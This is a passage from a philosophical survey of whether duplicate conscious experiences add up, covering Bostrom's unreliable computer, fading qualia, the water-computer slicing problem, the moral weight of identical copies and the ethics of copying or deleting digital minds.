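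Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, distinguish a fractional number of subjects from an indeterminate one. The number could be exactly 0.3589, or it could be indeterminate between zero and one without being any particular fraction. They argue that at least one of these must be possible, because on most scientific theories consciousness depends on processes that come in degrees. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a broadcast can reach more or fewer parts of a system. They note one exception, integrated information theory, whose mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects.

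Their conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's, because indeterminacy alone would make it true. They admit it's not obvious what would give a system one particular fraction rather than another. Even if a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one, the number of subjects might rise between those sizes in a straight line or along some other curve.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson also answer the objection that nobody can imagine being a fraction of a subject. They say the demand to imagine this is contradictory, because we would have to imagine the one definite thing it is like to be something that has no one definite thing it is like to be. This reply does not help Bostrom, because the experience in his unreliable computer does have a definite character, exactly the same as in the reliable one. We can imagine how it feels, but that doesn't show us what it would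 be for there to be less of it.

Bostrom considers a pain whose amount falls from 1 unit to 0.3 while it feels the same. He says there is less pain in precisely the sense that there is less when only one subject has a pain that two subjects had before. If we want to talk about subjects too, he suggests, we should perhaps allow fractions of them.

This explains the smaller quantity of experience by comparing it with a smaller number of subjects. But when two sufferers become one, we can point to someone who is no longer in pain, whereas when 1 becomes 0.3, we can't do that unless we already understand what 0.7 of a subject is. The comparison also depends on Duplication, because a believer in Unification denies that two subjects in exactly the same pain make more pain than one. Bostrom is right that the unreliable computer is a problem for both sides, but only believers in Duplication can make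 sense of the answer in his way.

### Fading qualia

If experience can shrink without changing its character, this affects a well-known argument about what conscious beings could be made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defended the principle that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs.

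Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of his brain would have experience, and he starts by supposing that it would not. He imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, while he watches a basketball game with a throbbing headache. On that supposition, he ends up as the unconscious copy, so his experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have removed it, and the laws of nature would contain a sudden jump unlike any we know. If it faded, at some stage he would see tepid pink instead of bright red and feel only a slight twinge instead of a throbbing headache.

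Chalmers calls the person at this halfway stage Joe. Because Joe's brain works just as the original did, he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains of a headache. He is rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is so unlikely that we should reject the assumption that led to it. John Searle had earlier described a version in which the patient tries to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice report a red object.

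Bostrom points out that in both stories the character of the experience changes. If the experience decreased only in quantity, Joe would still see the same bright red and would be right to say so. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's principle and accepts that the principle may be true for other reasons.

Bostrom's unreliable computer also gives no reason to think that Joe's experience would fade in this way. The quantity of experience falls in Bostrom's case because the parts become less reliable, whereas Chalmers's chips do exactly what the neurons did. Only someone who already thinks the material matters would expect the quantity to fall as chips replace Joe's neurons.

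Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, raises a further problem. If each reduction in quantity preserves the character of the experience, the silicon copy at the end is conscious after all. If the character is preserved only until the last step, a vivid experience disappears suddenly, the other outcome Chalmers rejected, and one Bostrom did not defend. Bostrom could answer that the last step removes only a tiny amount. Chalmers objected to sudden disappearance mainly because it would require a jump in the laws of nature, and there is no jump if the quantity approaches zero smoothly. But this answer assumes that quantity is a real feature of experience, which is what is in dispute.

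Mogensen's own solution is that Joe's consciousness becomes vague. Halfway through the surgery, it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and determinate that he has no other. No particular replacement ends his consciousness, and he never has a faded experience that he fails to notice. This would make sense if an experience is a pattern of brain activity, since it is vague how much silicon a brain can contain and still be a brain. Mogensen distinguishes these degrees of truth from the quantities of experience in Bostrom's view. It becomes less true that Joe is conscious as more neurons are replaced, but "someone is in pain" is no truer when two people are in pain than when one is.

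The working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) also defends sudden disappearance with an analogy. If you write "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing grows faint, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. The physical basis of an experience might weaken in the same way without affecting what the experience represents. A faint sentence is still one whole sentence, so perhaps Bostrom's unreliable computer has one whole experience with a poor physical basis.

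Mogensen's vagueness solution has its own problem if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. We would then expect Joe to go blind while still hearing the crowd, and to insist that he could see. To avoid this conclusion, Mogensen has to say that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern of brain activity. He acknowledges that this claim is controversial, although Chalmers accepts a similar view about experience itself.

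### The slicing problem

Bostrom accepts that a sheet of insulation can double an experience. Others have taken the same result as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues include it among their 14 challenges as the "slicing problem", a name given by Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, whose version uses a computer that runs on water.

In this computer, a stream of water in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. An AND-gate can be a place where two streams meet. If both are flowing, they collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe. If only one is flowing, it shoots past the cup and down a drain. With enough gates of this sort, the machine could in principle run any program. The gates have the same shape all the way through, so a thin sheet can slide in along the flow and divide every pipe and gate lengthwise. Each half then performs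 the whole computation, and dye added to one half never reaches the other. Pulling the sheet out makes a single computer again.

Suppose the computation produces an experience. If we count tokens, as Bostrom does, pressing a button that inserts the sheet creates a second experience, and pressing it again removes one of the two. More sheets would create more experiences, until the channels became too thin for water to flow through in practice. Copying a brain requires another brain's worth of matter, but here the water stays the same. This will be hard to accept for anyone who expects the amount of experience to be proportional to the amount of matter.

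It is less clear that a second experience should require more material. Someone can separate a thick rope into two thinner ones without adding any fibre, and someone who thinks computation produces experience has no reason to think that a water computer with wider pipes has more of it. The rope comparison is imperfect, since each new rope is thinner while each new experience is supposed to be as rich as the original. But that richness follows directly from the idea that experience depends on the program and not on how much material runs it. The water computer illustrates this idea vividly but adds no new argument against it.

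Counting types avoids the doubling, because two halves doing the same thing share one experience. But a stray drop of water can make the halves differ. If the slightest difference creates a second experience, then a trivial change still multiplies minds. If a second experience appears only when the difference reaches some threshold, the jump is still sudden but happens at a larger difference. If it emerges gradually, there are again fractions of an experience, and it is unclear which half is adding to the total. So Unification still faces the problem of degree, and it does so in cases where every part is perfectly reliable.

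One response is to reject the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness, and to identify consciousness with a physical field instead, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Cutting a field in two would leave each part with less energy than the whole, so there might be two experiences without any increase in the total amount of consciousness. It might also be impossible to cut some fields into two working copies, whatever the direction of the cut. Supporters hope that fields would also explain the unity of experience, because a field is a single thing spread through space.

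This removes the doubling only if the amount of consciousness follows something like energy, and the slicing problem provides no evidence that it does. Campero and colleagues describe some evidence that fields matter to the brain. Earl Miller's laboratory found that the neurons that hold a memory vary from trial to trial, which led Miller to suggest that electric fields keep the memory stable. But Campero and colleagues point out that rhythmic activity in the brain is compatible with a computational view of the mind. A field could be part of how the brain computes without being what makes it conscious.

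Campero and colleagues add a case that doesn't involve dividing the hardware, in which a single processor alternates between two programs, one step at a time. They ask whether the two experiences would merge, or whether one subject would have slices of each in turn. Bostrom's test suggests that there would be two experiences, because changing the input to one program would not affect the other, even though both run on all the same physical parts.

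Percy (2024) later took a more qualified view of computational theories in general, arguing that each one he examined eventually requires weakening one of three attractive claims: that computation makes a causal difference, that what a system is made of doesn't matter, or that only some systems are conscious. But he did not think the debate could be settled on principle alone, and he allowed that some complex algorithms, though none yet specified, might meet the challenge.

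## How much identical copies count morally

If Duplication is true, copying a happy brain adds a second happy experience, but that doesn't necessarily make the world twice as good. Believers in Duplication can give the second experience full value, some value or none. Believers in Unification don't face this choice, because they think copying adds no experience.

The number of people who have an experience might matter as well as the number of experiences. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question how to weigh the number of subjects who share one token experience against the number of token experiences. For example, if two people shared a headache, there would be one pain, but both people would have a reason to want it gone.

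### One simulation for certain, or a chance of a hundred

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines that a being called Omega appears with some news. All of humanity lives in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. The copies don't communicate, but they started from the same data and have stayed in step. The organisation that maintains them has nearly run out of money and has two options:

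- A: Shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe.
- B: Bet the remaining money, with a 1% chance of winning enough to keep all 100 copies and a 99% chance of having to shut them all down.

Omega lets you choose between A and B. The expected number of surviving copies is one under A and 0.01 × 100 = 1 under B. If the organisation picks the survivor at random, any particular copy also has a 1% chance of surviving either way. Someone who values each copy independently and adds up the values should therefore be indifferent. Dai nevertheless prefers A and guesses that most people would too. Dai attributes this preference to the intuition that losing some copies matters little as long as one lives on, which the essay calls "identical copy immortality".

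In the discussion below the essay, Dai asked whether a partial belief in Unification explains this preference, or whether people also think that two identical streams are worth less than twice as much as one. Unification makes A a hundred times better than B, because A is certain to preserve the only experience there is, while B has a 1% chance of preserving it. Even a small discount on repetition also favours A. If each copy after the first were worth 90% as much as the first, 100 copies would be worth 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, and a 1% chance of keeping them would be worth 0.901, compared with 1 for A. So we can infer very little about the size of the discount from a preference for A.

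One commenter suggested risk aversion as a simpler explanation. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last. If people avoid the gamble with simulations for the same reason, they must value later copies less, and that discount still needs an explanation.

People may also dislike risk for its own sake. We can test for this by replacing the copies with 100 different civilisations of equal value. Many people would probably still save one for certain rather than accept a 99% chance of losing them all, for reasons unrelated to copying. We can also suppose that the simulations contain only misery. Unification and a discount now favour the gamble, because 100 runs are less than 100 times as bad as one. Someone who dislikes risk in general would keep one miserable simulation running to rule out the worst result.

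Another commenter imagined that someone else is running 50 more copies that are certain to continue. In that case, indifference between A and B seems more reasonable. The table compares three ways of valuing copies, using an illustrative discount that makes *n* copies worth √*n*.

| | A: keep one | B: 1% chance of 100 | Shut down all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value for each copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
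| Full value, with 50 others safe | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Square-root discount | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Square-root discount, with 50 others safe | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.07 |
| Unification | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unification, with 50 others safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same commenter preferred both A and B to a third option, turning off all 100 servers and spending the money on a good time. Unification can't explain that preference when other copies are safe, because it makes all three options equal. Giving every copy full value explains the preference, but not why Dai prefers A when there are no other copies.

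A mixed rule fits both reactions. Suppose every copy is worth the same amount *c*, and having at least one copy adds an extra value *b*. With no others safe, A is worth *b* + *c* and B is worth 0.01*b* + *c*. With 50 others safe, both are worth *b* + 51*c*, while shutting everything down leaves *b* + 50*c*. Under this rule, Dai's preference is about avoiding extinction, and we can't infer from it whether the hundredth copy is worth less than the second.

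### Repeating a whole world

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks whether it would be better for an entire history of the universe to happen twice. If one run has value *x*, two exactly similar runs might be worth *x*, 2*x*, something in between, or even less than *x*. Schwitzgebel argues against the lowest answers with the example of a goldfish that forgets everything within thirty seconds and swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, enjoying the same reeds and greeting the same fish as if for the first time. Having already swum one lap doesn't seem to make another pointless, and stopping the goldfish would deprive it of something good.

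The example is persuasive about a creature that already exists and wants to continue existing, but less so about making a new copy, because nobody is disappointed if the copy never exists. The example also depends on each lap containing a new experience, which someone who extended Unification across time would deny.

Schwitzgebel allows that the first run might be special. A second *Mona Lisa* would presumably make the original less valuable, though he suspects that this reflects how we price scarce goods. He settles on the view that repetition adds value, perhaps by a smaller amount each time. If the additions don't shrink towards zero, endless repetition has infinite value. If each run were worth half as much as the one before, however, the total could never exceed 2*x*:

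*x* + *x*/2 + *x*/4 + *x*/8 + … = 2*x*

The appeal of variety gives some support for discounting identical copies. Forethought's *The Saturation View* compares a world containing a wide range of very good lives with an equally large world of copies of the first world's best-off person. Every life in the second world is at least as good as any in the first, so its total welfare is higher, but the first seems better. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines having to kill eight of ten people, nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and would kill eight Bobs and spare Alice.

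Neither example requires a copy's life to be worth less. Variety could be an additional good, like the value the mixed rule above gives to having at least one copy. In the case of Bob and Alice, variety might only break a tie between lives of equal value.

### Counting only distinct lives

On a stricter view, only distinct lives count, so any number of exact copies have the moral weight of one. One argument for this view uses the water computer from the slicing problem, which a thin sheet can divide into two working halves. Suppose the computer runs a person's mind. If the halves count as two people, inserting the sheet and then emptying one half kills somebody. Pouring away half the water without inserting the sheet kills nobody, because the remaining water carries on the computation. Both procedures leave the same half-full machine running the same mind, so it seems odd that only one of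 them is a killing. If identical halves count as one person, neither procedure kills anyone.

Believers in Duplication can reply by adding up experience instead of counting killings. If someone empties the extra half immediately, it has had almost no experience, so the two procedures have almost the same value. If it runs for a year first, the difference grows gradually. The sudden difference appears only if ending a life is bad apart from the experiences it prevents. In that case, it also appears when someone creates an entirely new kind of mind and destroys it a moment later, so copying isn't the source of the problem.

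Another reply is to weight minds by the amount of hardware that runs them. Each half then counts half as much as the whole, and pouring away half the water halves the total with or without the sheet. A second brain still doubles the total because it doubles the amount of matter. But widening the pipes would also increase the total, even though it leaves the computation unchanged.

The distinct-lives view would have large consequences for animals that live very similar lives. Farms kill perhaps 500 billion shrimp a year. Suppose, as a guess, that there are 10,000 meaningfully different shrimp minds at birth and that each could meet a million different environments. There would then be 10 billion possible distinct lives, or one for every 50 farmed shrimp. On this view, the other 49 of every 50 shrimp would add nothing to the badness of shrimp farming.

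Improving only some of the farms would then do little good. If the 50 copies of each life are scattered at random, a reform that reaches 90% of shrimp has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of reaching every copy of any given life, so it would remove only about 0.5% of the distinct bad lives.

If identical copies of an experience count only once, making shrimp farms more uniform would do good even if the average shrimp suffered more, because fewer kinds of bad life would exist. In the extreme case, trillions of shrimp suffering in tanks that matched atom for atom would be no worse than one shrimp suffering. It is also unclear why the copies would have to exist at the same time. If they don't, repeating suffering that has already happened does no further harm, and a torturer who could reset a victim's brain could repeat the same torture for a million years without making anything worse. These results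 are strong reasons to reject the view.

The shrimp calculation also has a factual problem, because real shrimp aren't exact copies. They have eyes, and what they see changes many times a second. Even if each hour of a shrimp's experience had only two equally likely versions, 40 hours would allow 2⁴⁰ different lives, or about 1.1 trillion, which is more than twice the number of shrimp farmed in a year.

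The estimate of 10 billion therefore holds only if slightly different lives count as the same. Unification doesn't support this, since it applies only to exact likeness, and neither does the water computer, whose halves match exactly. Anyone who says that the wrongness of killing depends on how much a mind differs from the most similar one that still exists would have to explain why a shrimp's pain matters less when its neighbour's pain resembles it.

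### Repeated pleasure and repeated pain

Much of the appeal of discounting identical copies comes from cases where their lives are good. Dai mentions a future in which a misguided AI fills the universe with identical copies of one mind in great pleasure, and most people see little value in it. Few would be as indifferent to a universe filled with copies of one mind in agony. Unification doesn't allow for this difference, because it applies equally to pleasure and pain. Someone who accepts Duplication can discount repeated pleasures and still count every repeated pain in full.

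Different rules for good and bad experiences need not create a sudden jump in value, even if the experiences lie on a continuum. Suppose *n* copies of an experience with welfare *w* are worth *w*√*n* when *w* is positive and *wn* when it is negative. Both values approach zero as *w* does, so there is no jump where good experiences give way to bad ones.

Lives that contain both pleasure and pain are more of a problem. Take a life with 10 units of pleasure and 6 of pain, and apply the rule to each part. The value of *n* copies is

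10√*n* − 6*n*

which is 4 for one copy, about 2.1 for two and about −0.7 for three. Three copies of a life worth living would be worse than none. Applying the rule to each life's overall balance avoids this result, but then it no longer tells us how to value a single copied pain within a good life.

Treating pleasure and pain alike also leads to problems, as a debate about repetition within one life shows. The philosopher Ben Bramble has defended the view that purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that this view must either treat pains differently, which would be deeply implausible, or accept that a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. If two people had already had every kind of pleasure and pain, and repetition never counted, then endless pleasure for one and endless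 pain for the other would make no difference to their welfare.

Bramble, in *Passé Pains*, accepts that pains can stop being bad for a person once they are "just more of the same". On his explanation, some people are unbothered by certain pains because they implicitly recognise the repetition. This doesn't extend to copies, because a copied brain in severe pain for the first time has no repetition to recognise and minds the pain exactly as much as the original does.

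### Larger experiences and more experiences

In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) thinks theories of welfare should take into account the size of an experience, which is easy to confuse with quantity. Trammell argues that one pain can be bigger than another of equal intensity, and therefore worse. For example, an ache in both arms may be worse than an ache in one, even if the ache is no more intense in either arm. Someone who gains sight in a blind eye also sees more than before, though the colours need not be any brighter.

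A change in the size of an experience alters what it is like, so its subject could notice the change, whereas a change in quantity, in Bostrom's sense, leaves the character of the experience exactly the same. The distinction also matters when a mind divides. If cutting the connection between a brain's hemispheres leaves two streams that each feel half the body, each stream may be about half the size of the original, so an ice bath might be about as bad as it was before the operation. But if someone makes an exact copy of a brain that is feeling an ice bath, Duplication implies that there are two full-size pains.

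Trammell compares a larger experience to a larger population, which can have more welfare even if everybody feels the same thing. The comparison works only if welfare adds up across subjects who feel exactly alike, so it gives no independent reason to reject Unification or a discount on copies.

### Minds that are cheap to copy

If digital minds can have welfare, copying could multiply it quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, so a few digital minds could soon grow to outnumber humans. They infer that the collective strength of these minds' claims would grow with their number. An equal basic income for everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive, and whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" could win an election. They suggest that, to prevent this, people who copied themselves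 might have to share their voting power with the copies.

Most of this reasoning doesn't depend on Duplication. Copies that did different jobs would soon have different experiences, and even a believer in Unification would count those separately. The paper leaves open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the original. Duplication matters if the copies stay identical, for example when a thousand of them live through the same pleasant afternoon.

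*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also proposes that beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. This would rule out treating a copy as inferior to the original. It doesn't imply that the two together have twice the claim of one, because each one's claim could be reduced equally.

Shulman and Bostrom list easy copying among the ways digital minds could become better than humans at turning resources into well-being. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that a large population can have a large total claim even if no member is unusually efficient. Shulman and Bostrom's points about cheaper living and faster thinking better support the idea that digital minds could be more efficient.

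Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later state Duplication outright in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative propositions. They write that, other things being equal, two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. The extra experience, they say, has exactly the same character, and the runs can take place on one computer or two, provided they are independent. They suggest that the quantity of experience might also vary in other respects, such as how unambiguously a system carries out the computation, which recalls Bostrom's unreliable computer. The proposition concerns the amount of experience, so someone could accept it and still discount the value of the second run.

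### Many conversations on shared chips

It can be hard to say what counts as an independent run on the hardware that companies use for AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often run on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that interweave the computations for many conversations. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) supposes that one such conversation would be conscious if run alone, and asks what would follow. A cluster could then contain many interwoven minds on one view, but at most one on another. Shiller finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

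These conversations usually differ, so Unification would not reduce them to one experience. The puzzle is whether computations that share parts belong to separate minds, and it would arise even if no two minds were alike. Bostrom's problem would also arise if a cluster ran the same conversation twice, with the same inputs and no random variation. His test of counterfactual independence supports counting two experiences in that case, as it did for two programs taking turns on one processor.

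Bostrom and Shulman count two runs equally whether they use separate machines or take turns on the same chips. Someone who thinks a mind needs its own hardware would disagree. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular physical parts perform its main functions consistently and for that system alone. Human brains score fairly high by this measure, but ordinary computers do not, because they reuse the same parts for many purposes. Shiller suggests that enbrainment may affect both whether a system has mental states and how we should tell one mind from another. If it does, there might be a stronger case for counting two runs as two experiences when they use separate machines than when they take turns on the same chips.

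### Deleting a duplicate

Digital copying also complicates the ethics of death. In *Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 draft, Schwitzgebel considers AI persons who could divide and merge at will. The excerpt he published as *New in Draft* describes an AI person called Shriya, who duplicates herself. If the duplicate stops existing the next day, the loss seems much less tragic than an ordinary human death. The loss becomes more serious as the two lives diverge, with one working late in a laboratory and the other raising a child.

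Schwitzgebel thinks this leaves us with a dilemma. We can keep a sharp line between life and death and accept that some deaths hardly matter, or we can treat death as a matter of degree and so preserve its moral importance. The degree might depend on how much the deleted person differs from whoever remains. But suppose two duplicates separated twenty years ago and have since lived almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. Each may have a spouse who loves that particular person and would not be consoled by the existence of a very similar stranger.

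A copy's purpose might also matter. Schwitzgebel cites an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone facing a hard choice creates a thousand duplicates to think it over. If nine hundred reach the same conclusion, the original follows their advice, and the duplicates cease to exist. The duplicates might despair, or they might regard themselves as brief instances of a person who continues to live.

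How much a deletion resembles a death is a separate question from how much experience it prevents. If a day-old duplicate of Shriya is deleted, her twin still has almost everything she had, so the deletion may be only slightly like a death. But the duplicate might still have had decades of happy experience ahead of her. Because her life would soon have differed from her twin's, neither Unification nor giving exact copies less weight removes that loss.
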